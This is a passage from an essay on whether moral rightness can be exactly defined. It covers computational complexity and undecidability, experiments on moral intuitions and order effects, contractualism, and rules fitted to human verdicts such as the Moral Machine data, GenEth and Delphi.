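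This assumes that the charity can look up the value of each plan. But it must predict the consequences, and Stenseke reports that calculating probabilities in a large network of causes is "NP-hard", even if an approximate answer will do. Computer scientists call a method fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve, and NP is the class for which a fast method can check a proposed solution. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give us a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no fast method solves every case of an NP-hard problem.

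Following a rule may take less computation. The Golden Rule, for example, says that we should treat others as we would like them to treat us. A person with ten possible acts and 20 preferences can compare every act with every preference in 200 steps. But a judge who followed this version of the rule could not send anyone to prison, because he wouldn't want to go there himself. If he instead considered the preferences of 1,000 other people, each with 20 preferences, he would need 200,000 steps. That is still easy for a computer, but finding out what all those people prefer is harder.

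Other theories based on duties require more calculation. Suppose that an act is right only if it follows the most beneficial stable pattern of behaviour, where "stable" means that nobody could gain by departing from the pattern alone. Finding that pattern is NP-hard in general. Stenseke concludes that duties are often no easier to compute than consequences.

Virtue theories emphasise learning from experience, as Aristotle did. A standard formula gives a number of examples that is enough to learn from:

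*n = (1/ε) ln(H/δ)*

Here H is the number of possible theories the learner considers, ε is the share of new cases she may get wrong, and δ is the chance that she does worse than that. In the earlier example with ten yes-or-no features, fewer than 10²⁴ sets of verdicts fit some additive theory, which gives each feature a weight. A learner who assumes that some additive theory is correct needs at most 583 examples to have a 95 percent chance of judging at least 90 percent of new cases correctly. If she allows for all 2^1,024 possible sets of verdicts, the formula gives more than 7,000 examples, although there are only 1,024 different cases.

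Assumptions about what the answer looks like make learning much easier, but the examples can't show that the assumptions are true. The learner also has to find the weights. There are fast methods for this if all her examples are correct, but if some are mistakes, finding the weights that fit the most examples is NP-hard. Anyone who tries to recover a standard of rightness from verdicts that are only usually correct faces the same problem, though a computer could probably solve it with only ten features.

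### Questions that no method can answer

Some problems are undecidable, which means that no method, however slow, gives the correct answer in every case. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that determining whether a computer program will eventually stop is one of these problems. Suppose we had a method that was always correct. We could then write a program that applies the method to its own code and does the opposite of what the method predicts, running for ever if the method predicts that it will stop. The method would be wrong about this program, so no such method can exist.

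Suppose a rule says that it is wrong to start a program that will ever open a certain dam and flood a village. Take any program that has no control over the dam, and add an instruction to open the dam when the program finishes. The altered program floods the village if and only if the original program would finish. So a method that could always tell which programs the rule forbids could also tell which programs finish, and Turing proved that no method can always do that. The rule is still exact, because every program either will open the dam or won't. An engineer can follow it by starting only programs that she has proved to be safe.

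Stenseke uses a related theorem to argue more broadly that there can never be a decidable moral language as long as people disagree about what moral words mean. This doesn't follow. Mathematicians used to disagree about whether 1 is a prime number, but on either definition of "prime", we can use a simple method to check whether a number is prime.

### Which results depend on unproved assumptions

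Turing's theorem and the count of the charity's combinations don't depend on any unproved assumption. The NP-hardness results show that fast methods don't exist if P and NP are different, which hasn't been proved.

Other arguments in computer science relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers found simpler proofs within days. Hundreds of studies rely on the hypothesis, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Any argument that a moral problem is hard because the hypothesis is true has lost its support. But Beame's *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting* (2024) had noted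 that the hypothesis was a stronger conjecture than the claim that P and NP are different, so the weaker claim may still be true.

### Exact but unusable definitions

Stenseke's results suggest that no machine could quickly find the best act in every possible situation, and people presumably couldn't either. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. But the results are about the hardest cases, and many real choices are small or have patterns that make them easier. The results also concern decision procedures, so they leave open whether there is a correct criterion of rightness.

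A definition can be exact and still be of little use, as an example from chess shows. A position is winning for a player if she can force checkmate whatever her opponent does. This definition settles every position, and a computer can apply it when only a few pieces are left. But nobody has worked out whether White has a winning position at the start of the game. Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that how hard an answer is to compute matters to philosophy, even when we know the answer is computable. Similarly, someone could know the definition of "right" and, in one sense, have all the information she needs, but still not know what to do.

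Stenseke suggests that moral theories should ask only for computations that people can carry out. That is sensible for a decision procedure, but if it were part of the criterion of rightness, the charity could make its choice of projects wrong just by buying a faster computer, because it could then have found a better combination. This may be acceptable if "right" depends on what the agent could reasonably work out, but is much less plausible if it depends on what the act will actually do.

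Daniel Dennett argued in *The Moral First Aid Manual* (1988) that philosophers pay too little attention to the limits on people's time. He asked whether the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was good or bad. Years later people still could not say, since it had alarmed the public but might have prevented something worse. If we can't evaluate an event even afterward, we can hardly expect to calculate the value of every option in advance.

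Dennett also imagined a philosophy department that has to award a twelve-year fellowship to the most promising graduate student in the country. A quarter of a million people apply, and reading all their applications properly would use up the money for the award. He suggested the department first eliminate many candidates by a few crude tests, such as their grades, then hold a lottery to reduce the rest to perhaps 50 or 100, and read only those applications carefully. This would almost certainly miss the best candidate. Some of the losers could prove they were better than the winner, and the department could reply only that it had to stop somewhere.

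Dennett thought moral deliberation has to work in a similar way. We can always think of another consideration, so we need what he called "conversation-stoppers", such as "But that would be breaking a promise". These end the discussion even though someone could still question them. A first aid manual for morality would contain rules like these, chosen in advance for people who will have no time to think.

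This explains well why people would use rules that sometimes fail. But the department would need its lottery even if it had a perfect definition of "most promising", so people's use of moral rules of thumb is little evidence about whether "right" has an exact definition.

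## Experiments on the rules of thumb people use

People may rely on moral rules of thumb without knowing which ones. To identify these rules, psychologists write pairs of cases that differ in a single respect and check whether people judge them differently. They can then ask people to explain any difference in their judgments.

### Rules that people follow but can't state

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested three rules this way. In several of their cases, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people:

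- Frank can push a man off a footbridge into the boxcar's path, which will kill him but slow the boxcar and save the five.
- Evan can do the same by pulling a lever that drops the man from the footbridge.
- Jeff can pull a lever to stop the man from falling, or leave it alone and let him fall.
- Dennis can pull a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track, but the lever also drops a man onto that track.

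On a website, 332 people rated cases like these from 1 ("forbidden") through 4 ("permissible") to 7 ("obligatory"). They then saw some of the pairs they had rated differently, side by side, and explained why their ratings differed. The researchers counted an explanation as adequate if it mentioned a real difference between the cases that could account for the ratings.

| Rule | Boxcar cases compared | Difference in average rating | Adequate explanations, all pairs |
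|---|---|---|---|
| Causing harm is worse than letting it happen | Evan and Jeff | 0.70 | 81% |
| Harming someone by touching him is worse than harming him without contact | Frank and Evan | 1.07 | 60% |
| Harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect | Evan and Dennis | 0.50 | 32% |

The researchers tested each rule on six pairs of cases. In all 18 pairs, the average ratings differed in the direction the rule predicted, though in one pair the difference could easily have been due to chance.

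Most people could state the rule about causing harm, but few could state the one about means and side effects. In 22 percent of explanations for that second rule, people admitted they were unsure how to justify their ratings, and in 17 percent they denied that the two cases differed morally. Others invented facts, such as that the man might survive. People could usually see that physical contact had influenced them, but they did not always approve of its influence. One wrote that the pushing had seemed worse than the lever but that this view "is hard to justify now".

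The study is better evidence that people don't know a rule than that they do, because someone who correctly explained the difference between Evan and Jeff might have worked it out only when she saw the two cases together. The ratings also varied a good deal from person to person, so many people may not follow the rule about means at all, despite the average difference of half a point.

In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) found a similar gap in a larger online study. About 85 percent of people said a passenger may turn a runaway train away from five people and towards one, but only 12 percent said a man may push someone in front of it. Judgments varied little with age, sex, education or religion, and most people could not justify the pattern. So a definition of "right" based on the rules people state would probably miss one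 that affects their judgments, and might include another that they reject once they notice it.

### The comparison with grammar

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls compared describing our sense of justice to describing our sense of grammar. English speakers can tell at once that "the big red barn" sounds right and "the red big barn" doesn't, but few can say why. Linguists look for principles that would sort sentences as speakers do, and these go far beyond the rules children learn at school. Rawls thought that an accurate description of our sense of justice might also need principles that nobody cites in everyday life, and perhaps some fairly sophisticated mathematics.

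John Mikhail, who had criticised Sunstein for describing moral errors without describing moral competence, tried to write out some of the hidden rules. His fullest account is *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011). He thinks that before we judge an act, our minds turn a description of it into a kind of diagram. For Frank, the steps go roughly as follows:

1. Put the events in order. Frank pushes the man, the man falls, the boxcar hits him and slows down, and the five people survive.
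2. Identify causes and effects. "Frank kills the man" becomes "Frank does something that causes the man to die".
3. Mark the effects as good or bad. A death is bad, and preventing a death is good.
4. Work out what Frank intends. Without evidence to the contrary, assume that he wants the good effect. Whatever leads to it is a means, and whatever branches off from that chain is a side effect.
5. Look for acts of a forbidden type. Harmful contact without a person's consent is battery, and the man presumably doesn't consent.
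6. Apply the rules. Frank commits battery as a means to his goal, and that is forbidden.

For Dennis, the first three steps give similar results, but the fourth gives a different one. The five people are safe once the boxcar leaves the main track, whether or not it hits anyone on the other track, so the harm to the man is a side effect. Mikhail's rules allow harmful side effects if the good outweighs the bad and there is no better option. This is a version of the doctrine of double effect, which theologians and philosophers have debated for centuries.

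Mikhail's rule for Frank concerns battery because Frank needs the boxcar to hit the man. He doesn't strictly need the man to die, since the boxcar would slow down even if the man somehow survived.

Mikhail's rules are far more exact than anything most people can say about these cases, and they are stated almost entirely in descriptive terms. They show that at least part of what people's verdicts depend on can be written down. But he worked them out for a small set of cases, mostly about trolleys, and it's hard to know how many more rules ordinary life would require.

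The main criticism is that people may not have a separate moral grammar. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between acting and not acting, and between means and side effects, also affect nonmoral judgments. Their evidence suggests that these distinctions influence moral verdicts through our ordinary thinking about causes and intentions. If so, Mikhail's rules might predict moral verdicts correctly even though the mind has no dedicated system for producing them.

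Cushman and colleagues also thought that a single grammar-like mechanism fitted their results badly, since people were aware of some rules and not others. This is weaker evidence, because people are also aware of only some of the rules of their language. Most English speakers can explain how to form a plural, but not why "big" comes before "red".

Rawls noticed a limit to the comparison with grammar that matters more for a definition of "right". Someone who discovers the rule behind her moral verdicts may decide that the verdicts were mistaken, as some people did when they noticed the effect of physical contact, whereas linguists who discover the rules English speakers follow can't conclude that the speakers have all been wrong about English. So a complete moral grammar would be an exact theory of what people call right, which might not be what is right. *Moral Knowledge Without Justification?*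 (Schwind 2014) accepts the comparison as an account of how we come to make moral judgments, but treats the question of what justifies them separately.

### Verdicts that depend on order and wording

A rule isn't flawed merely because people can't state it, but a verdict is hard to defend if it depends on which case someone happened to read first.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophers avoid this problem, using two well-known cases. In Switch, a bystander saves five people by diverting a boxcar toward one other person. In Push, he saves them by shoving a man in front of it. People who read Push first tend to disapprove of both actions, while people who read Switch first tend to accept Switch and then condemn Push. The order of the cases affected professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities by about the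 same amount (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2012, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*).

The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012), 62 percent of those who read Switch first later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46 percent of those who read Push first. When the researchers arranged another pair of cases to sway opinion the same way, the figures were 70 and 28 percent. Some philosophers had apparently picked a principle to fit the verdicts they had just given.

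Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tested whether philosophers would do better when encouraged to reflect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or Drop (in which a lever drops the man) on a scale from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad").

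Switch's average rating went from 3.2 (slightly good) when it came first to 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second. Among those who read Switch and Push, 24 percent rated both the same if Switch came first, and 45 percent if Push did. Philosophers were no less affected than the others. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated their two cases the same rose from 26 to 56 percent when Switch came second. Telling people to reflect roughly doubled the time they took but did not reduce the effect.

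The same people also chose between two programmes for dealing with a disaster. In one version, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Some participants read that programme A will save 200 of them for certain, and that programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Others read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under A 600 people will die, and under B there is a one-in-four chance that nobody will die and a three-in-four chance that all 800 will. On average, each programme saves 200 people. Yet in the first scenario they read, 32 percent of philosophers chose the gamble when the programmes were described in terms of people saved, and 79 percent when they were described in terms of deaths. For non-philosophers the figures were 43 and 83 percent.

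Perhaps people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", and "600 will die" as "at least 600 will die". It would then make sense for them to choose differently depending on the wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman replied that, if so, the wording should have had the same effect in the second scenario people read as in the first. Instead, people's second answers moved towards their first ones.

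The evidence about principles is weaker than the evidence about verdicts. In the 2015 study, 59 percent of philosophers who read Switch first endorsed double effect, compared with 62 percent of those who read it second, so the earlier result did not recur. The 2015 study differed from the earlier one in several ways, and too few of its participants were in comparable conditions to settle whether the earlier result holds.

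Reflective equilibrium starts from considered judgments, so these results should worry philosophers who use it. Two careful people could begin with different verdicts because they met the cases in a different order. The philosopher Michael Otsuka has suggested that order influenced philosophers' own verdicts. In some trolley cases the side track loops back, so the five are saved only if the trolley hits the one person. Most philosophers think it is permissible to turn the trolley in these cases, but they first met them alongside Switch. When Otsuka showed students a similar case after one like Push, most of those who gave an opinion thought that turning the trolley was wrong. His show of hands is not strong evidence, and when Schwitzgebel and Cushman took a quick look at published papers, they found no strong link between the order of the cases and the author's conclusions.

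### Two rules that may misfire

In *Moral Heuristics* (2005), Sunstein collected rules that he thought were sensible in general but led people astray in unusual cases. One is that we should punish betrayal and never reward it. In an experiment he cites, by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, people chose between two cars with different air bags. In a serious accident, the driver of the first car has a 2 percent chance of dying. The driver of the second has a 1 percent chance, plus a 0.01 percent chance that the air bag will kill her. More than two thirds of people chose the first car, although its driver was about twice as likely to die. When the extra risk didn't come from the air bag, people chose the safer option, so misreading the numbers doesn't explain their choice.

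Another rule is to punish people in proportion to how outrageous their conduct is. Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov asked people to set penalties for companies whose vaccines or birth control pills had harmed someone. In one case, a larger penalty would make the company try harder to produce a safer product. In the other, it would make the company stop selling the product, leaving only less safe ones on the market. Most people, including a group of judges, chose the same penalty in both cases.

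The air bag is the more convincing example, because nearly everyone who buys one wants it to keep her alive. Someone could still say that she would rather run a larger risk of dying than risk being killed by a safety device. The penalties are more controversial, because people who think punishment should depend only on what the offender deserves would say the judges were right to ignore what the company would do next.

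### Mistaken by what standard?

Sunstein's answer is to assume as little as possible. He relies on what he calls weak consequentialism, the view that consequences matter to some extent and that violations of rights can count as bad consequences. He thinks people with very different moral theories could accept this and agree that some rules misfire. This works for the air bag but less well for the penalties, because the people who disagree with him there think these consequences should not matter at all.

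Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Liane Young and Fiery Cushman tried to avoid choosing a standard. *Moral Intuitions* (2010) draws on the psychological idea of attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one. For example, people who overestimate how many words end in "ing" seem to be judging how easily such words come to mind. Moral wrongness may be hard to detect too. If it depends on consequences, we would have to predict them, and if it depends on which rules everyone could accept, we would have to work out those rules. So people may instead ask themselves an easier question, such as how bad they feel when they imagine the act.

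This is a good argument that moral intuitions are heuristics if wrongness is hard to detect, whatever wrongness turns out to be. But it doesn't show that there is anything to detect. If calling an act wrong only expresses how we feel about it, as some expressivists think, a person who consults her feelings has not replaced a hard question with an easy one.

In *Moral Satisficing* (2010), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that we should judge a heuristic by how well it works in a particular environment, not by how closely it imitates an ideal calculation. He thinks that in most moral situations nobody can determine the best act, so it makes no sense to measure people against it. Many people, for example, follow the rule "If there is a default, do nothing about it". In the figures he used, about 28 percent of Americans and 99.9 percent of French people were potential organ donors. Gigerenzer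 thinks that people in both countries were following this rule, but Americans had to opt in, while the French were potential donors unless they opted out.

This is a plausible explanation of the difference. But there may be a best act even if nobody can work out which it is. And although Gigerenzer doesn't need an exact optimum, to say that a rule works well in France he needs some view about what it should achieve, such as saving the lives of people who need a kidney.

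We can sometimes detect mistakes with a much weaker standard. By supervenience, redescribing a programme can't change whether it is right, because the programme stays the same. Suppose exactly one of the two disaster programmes is the right choice. If the gamble is right, then 21 percent of philosophers chose wrongly in one group and 68 percent in the other, an average of 44.5 percent. If the certain option is right, the figures are 79 and 32 percent, an average of 55.5 percent. Either way, we know that many philosophers chose wrongly, even if we don't know which ones.

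If both programmes are permissible, nobody chose wrongly, though it would still be strange if the wording determined who lives. A philosopher who becomes consistent may still be wrong, because she could always choose the gamble or always choose the certain option, and the experiment can't show which choice is right.

### What people would agree to

*Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard that many moral rules may approximate. Contractualists hold, roughly, that an act is right if it accords with what people would agree to. Ideally, everyone affected would negotiate, but this usually takes too long. So we imagine what others would say, rely on agreements we have already made, or adopt general rules, such as standing in line.

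To make "what people would agree to" precise, the theory borrows a formula from the mathematician John Nash. Let u₁ and u₂ be what two people get from a deal, and d₁ and d₂ what they would have without one. Among the deals that leave neither person worse off, the predicted one maximises the product of their gains:

*(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)*

Suppose two people must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second, and both get nothing if they can't agree. If the first person gets x tokens, the product of their payoffs is x × 2(10 − x), which is largest when x is 5. Maximizing the product therefore splits the tokens equally, giving them $5 and $10. A utilitarian who wanted the largest total, and counted a dollar as worth the same to both, would give all ten tokens to the second person. The total would be $20 instead of $15, but the first person would have no reason to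 agree.

The theory explains why good rules have exceptions. A customer who has been given the wrong coffee can go straight to the counter, because the others in line would presumably accept this. A man who lends his weapons while sane would probably agree that nobody should return them if he goes mad. Cephalus's rule would then be a substitute for asking him that takes less effort.

*When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with a story about a man who can earn a large sum by painting his neighbour's house blue while the neighbour can't be reached. Suppose he would earn $1 million and repainting the house would cost $10,000. A strict rule against interfering with other people's property forbids painting it. A comparison of total costs and benefits allows it, even if the neighbour gets nothing. But the neighbour would presumably agree only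 if he received enough of the money. Participants' judgments best fitted the account based on what the neighbour would agree to, since they thought painting the house was permissible if he got a large enough share.

An earlier study, *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020), asked participants about a lake where a few people can safely use a powerful new fishing hook, but the fish will die out if many do. Participants were less willing to let one man use the hook if many others would also like to, even when the others weren't going to. They seemed to be asking "What if everybody did that?", which is a way of working out which rule a community could accept. Children showed the same pattern.

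If people use rules to save effort, they should think harder when more is at stake. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023) raised the stakes in two dilemmas and found that people relied less on a general rule and more on a slower method. This supports the idea that people trade accuracy for effort. It doesn't specifically support the idea that they are trying to predict an agreement, because a utilitarian who normally follows rules should also calculate when lives depend on it.

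In *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier object to the theory as a whole because theorists can combine other moral standards with limits on time and effort in the same way, and explain many of the same rules as shortcuts to the best consequences. The house-painting study is valuable because it separates the two explanations, but it covers an unusual kind of case and doesn't show that people's rules about killing, lying or pushing men off footbridges also come from agreements.

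Levine and colleagues accept that their theory leaves some judgments out. Many people condemn incest even between consenting adults, and parents feel obliged to care for infants, who can't bargain. Lloyd's *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* argues that there are more exceptions than they allow, including judgments about animals and people who don't exist yet. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) adds that how much thinking people can do does not by itself determine which method they use. Levine and colleagues have since revised the theory in reply to such criticisms. Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues have begun to develop a mathematical model of how people imagine these negotiations in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* (2025).

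Turning the theory into a definition of "right" raises a further difficulty. Mullen and Bauman (2026) argue in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism* that we also have to ask whether the existing distribution of wealth and power is just. Suppose an employer and a worker can earn $100 together. If neither has any alternative, Nash's formula gives them $50 each. But if the employer could earn $80 by hiring someone else, and the worker would otherwise earn nothing, the employer gets $90 and the worker $10.

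Both are better off with this deal than without it, yet many people would think it unfair. They may be considering what the two would agree to if neither knew who would be the employer and who the worker, as in Rawls's theory of justice. A definition of "right" as what people would agree to would have to specify which of these two agreements counts.

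## Rules fitted to large sets of human verdicts

Researchers can collect many verdicts and have a computer search for a formula that fits them, instead of testing suspected rules one at a time. If the formula also predicts new verdicts, it has captured something about how people judge. But like a complete moral grammar, it could still misidentify which acts are right.

### A network trained on Jack and Jill

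The particularist Jonathan Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes on a number. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones.

The philosopher Marcello Guarini trained networks on verdicts about very short stories. "Jack kills Jill" was permissible if it saved innocent lives, but not if Jack made lots of money. Wallach (2007) reports in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* that Guarini's first network learned from 22 such cases and did fairly well on 38 more, but could not give a principle or a reason for its answers. It could also treat men and women differently unless the training cases showed Jack and Jill doing the same things.

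Guarini trained a later network on 59 cases, tested it on 267, and then examined how it worked. He had trained it to classify killing someone to escape an imposed burden as impermissible. Killing might have counted against the act and escaping the burden in its favour, or the combination might have counted against the act as an indivisible whole, as an extreme holist might say. To find out, Guarini tested the parts separately. The network classified "Jill kills Jack" as impermissible, although he had never trained it on a killing with no motive or consequence. When he replaced "kills" with a meaningless code, so that Jill escaped a burden by doing something unspecified to Jack, the network classified the act as permissible.

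Guarini concluded that each feature always pushes the network's verdict in the same direction, though how strongly it pushes can depend on the other features. This is a compromise between Ross's list of duties and Dancy's holism. It shows that a network can learn something like principles from examples, so learning from examples doesn't have to be an alternative to having principles. But the result is weak evidence about morality because it depends on the cases Guarini chose. If those cases had included features that count for an act in some situations and against it in others, as in the compost example, the network could have learned that too.

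### Rules inferred from experts' verdicts

Guarini had to work out what his network had learned, but some programs output the rule they infer. Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe one, GenEth, that learns from ethicists. The ethicists use whole numbers to rate how far each of two actions satisfies or violates certain duties, and say which action is preferable. GenEth starts with a rule that allows any action to count as preferable to any other, and tightens it until it fits all the verdicts.

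One example is about when a car should take control from its driver. The first four cases were:

- The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. The car should not take control.
- The driver keeps drifting out of his lane, with nothing ahead. The car should take control.
- The driver is speeding to get a passenger to a hospital. The car should not take control.
- The driver starts to brake for a bale of hay, and the vehicle close behind would run into him. The car should take control.

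Write Δ for how much better action A satisfies a duty than action B does. From these cases, GenEth inferred that A is preferable to B if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. Δ(staying in lane) ≥ 1
2. Δ(preventing a collision) ≥ 1
3. Δ(staying in lane) ≥ −1, Δ(respecting the driver's autonomy) ≥ −1 and Δ(preventing imminent harm to people) ≥ −3

This rule is exact, and it fits all four verdicts. But in another of the Andersons' cases, a person is in front of the car, and the driver can't change lanes and hasn't begun to brake. The ethicists judged that the car should take control. Leaving the driver in control is better by 2 for autonomy and worse by 2 for preventing harm. Since −2 is above the limit of −3, the third condition holds, and the rule favours leaving the driver in control, even though the driver will hit the person. GenEth revises its rule when someone enters a case like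 this, but until then no one can detect the mistake from the rule alone.

To test the program, the Andersons asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas. The ethicists agreed with GenEth's rules in 123 of their 140 answers, or 88 percent. This figure probably overstates the program's success, because 60 percent of the questions came from cases it had learned from, and one of the ethicists had worked on the project. The Andersons also think that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists disagree, so they would not expect GenEth to settle a dilemma like the medical researcher's.

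The rules are not definitions in descriptive terms either. To apply the one about cars, someone must first judge how seriously an action violates a driver's autonomy, which is partly a moral question.

### Fifteen million decisions about driverless cars

The Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked people whom a driverless car should kill when it can't save everyone. It collected about 40 million decisions from people in more than 200 countries. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) used 15,226,477 of them, all about an empty car that must either stay on course and kill one group of pedestrians or swerve and kill another. The groups included 20 types of character, such as girls, executives, criminals and dogs. In some dilemmas, one group was crossing legally and the other illegally.

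The researchers began with three explicit models. Their "utilitarian" model gives each type of character a value and adds up the values on each side. Their "deontological" model ignores who the pedestrians are and applies two penalties, one for swerving and one for crossing illegally. The "hybrid" model combines the two and has 22 weights. If L and R are the totals for the left and right sides, the models predict:

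*share of people who save the left side = e^L / (e^L + e^R)*

The predicted share is 50 percent if the totals are equal, 73 percent if the left side's total is higher by 1, and 88 percent if it is higher by 2.

The researchers then trained a neural network with more than 3,000 weights on the same decisions. Given enough data, it predicted people's choices better than the hybrid model did, so the hybrid model must have missed some pattern in those choices.

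The dilemmas where the hybrid model's predictions are furthest from the data are the obvious place to look for what it was missing. In the dilemma with the largest error, the car was heading towards a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4 percent of 649 people let the car kill the humans. The hybrid model predicted 11.5 percent, and the network 16.8 percent. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11 and 26 percent of people made this choice. Chance could hardly produce such a high figure among 649 people, so something had probably gone wrong with the data for that dilemma, and adding a rule to fit it would have made the model worse.

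Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the hybrid model with the network instead of with the data. Let f be the share of people who would really make a certain choice, y the share in the data, g the explicit model's prediction, and σ² the variance of the noise in the data. Then:

*average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ²*

Errors measured against the data therefore include the noise. If the network's prediction takes the place of y, the noise drops out and the network's own errors come in, which is an improvement once there is enough data to make those errors small. The method, which they call scientific regret minimization, has four steps:

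1. Find the dilemmas where the explicit model and the network disagree most.
2. Read them and work out what they have in common.
3. Add a rule that covers it, and fit the model again.
4. Repeat until the explicit model predicts about as well as the network.

In the first round, many of the largest disagreements involved a human crossing illegally in the car's path and an animal crossing legally on the other side. In one of these dilemmas, 30 percent of 2,541 people chose to kill the human. The network predicted 27 percent, but the hybrid model predicted 70 percent, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together exceeded the difference in value between the human and the animal. The researchers added a rule that favours humans over animals, whatever the signal shows. Another group of errors led them to add a rule that favours the young over the old.

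These were two of the six contrasts that the Moral Machine's designers had built into the experiment. The researchers then added the other four: fat and fit, male and female, high and low status, and more and fewer characters. In later rounds they added finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people, and then rules for combinations, such as a car heading towards humans crossing illegally when the alternative is to hit animals.

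| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Deontological | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | 75.6% |
| Hybrid with six contrasts | 76.0% |
| With finer contrasts | 76.4% |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4% |
| With three-way combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Majority choice in each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is roughly the best any model could do, because people disagree. Even someone who knew the majority's choice in every dilemma would be wrong about a fifth of the individual decisions. The explicit model is as accurate as the network and within four percentage points of this limit. It could fairly be called long, since it has 211 weights by my count of the published ones, but the 189 weights added to the hybrid model improved its accuracy by only 1.2 points.

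### Whether anyone can read the result

Each of the final model's 211 weights has a label, so people can read the model, unlike the network. But they can't safely interpret the weights one at a time. A dog has a higher weight (0.333) than an old man (0.271) or a homeless person (0.208). This doesn't mean that people would rather save the dog, because the rule about humans and animals has a weight of 1.034 in the humans' favour.

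"Save humans rather than animals" also shows that a rule that seems to need endless exceptions may be short when stated with the right concept. It takes five words, but in terms of the network's inputs, which are the numbers of each type of character on each side, it depends on a combination of at least 20 features. The researchers also tried an automatic search through the more than 11,000 combinations of two and three features, and the resulting model did worse than their own did after one round.

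Agrawal and colleagues tested three of their discoveries on new participants. The clearest was that people protect criminals less than other humans. When the person was crossing legally in the car's path, 88 percent of participants chose to save a homeless man over a dog, but only 65 percent chose to save a criminal over a dog.

In dilemmas with no crossing signal, people also seemed to give women, but not men, the benefit of the doubt about whether they were crossing legally. When a man was in the car's path and a woman was on the other side, 14 percent of people saved the man, well below 25 percent, the average of the rates for men crossing legally and men crossing illegally. When the woman was in the car's path, 55 percent saved her, close to the corresponding average of 50 percent.

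The evidence for the third discovery is doubtful. In the Moral Machine data, people were less forgiving of children who crossed illegally if an adult was with them. In one comparison, 64 percent saved a boy crossing alone, and 52 percent saved a boy crossing with a man. The supplementary figures for the new experiment show the opposite, with 64 percent for the boy alone and 71 percent for the boy with the man. Either two columns are swapped or the effect was reversed.

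An accurate model of these choices has to include the bias against men and weights that favour fit people over fat ones. A theory of what is right would probably leave both out, and so would predict people's choices less well. Changes that improve a model of what people choose can therefore make it a worse theory of what they ought to choose.

The method also depends on researchers to notice what a group of dilemmas has in common. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) describes a way to automate parts of this work. That would make it easier to extract readable rules from larger sets of verdicts.

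### Delphi

The Moral Machine covers one kind of emergency, but Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a verdict on almost any act described in English. Its developers trained it on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations from existing datasets. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) explains that crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, supplied these judgments. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues later published the work in a scientific journal as *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025).

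Delphi agreed with human judgments about 90 percent of the time, according to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*. Its output could also depend on context. It labeled ignoring a phone call from one's boss "bad", with or without the words "during workdays", but justifiable for someone in a meeting, an exception no programmer had written.

Other verdicts were harder to defend. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi accepted spending $15, $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, and objected only at $15 billion. Users soon got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocide statements, and within days the developers added a disclaimer to the website. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi rated becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable".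 The developers acknowledged that Delphi had trouble with illegal acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry.

People went looking for these failures, so the failures don't show how often Delphi went wrong in ordinary use. But a definition has to hold in every case, so agreement with human verdicts in 90 percent of them is not enough.

### Why a trained network is not an explicit definition

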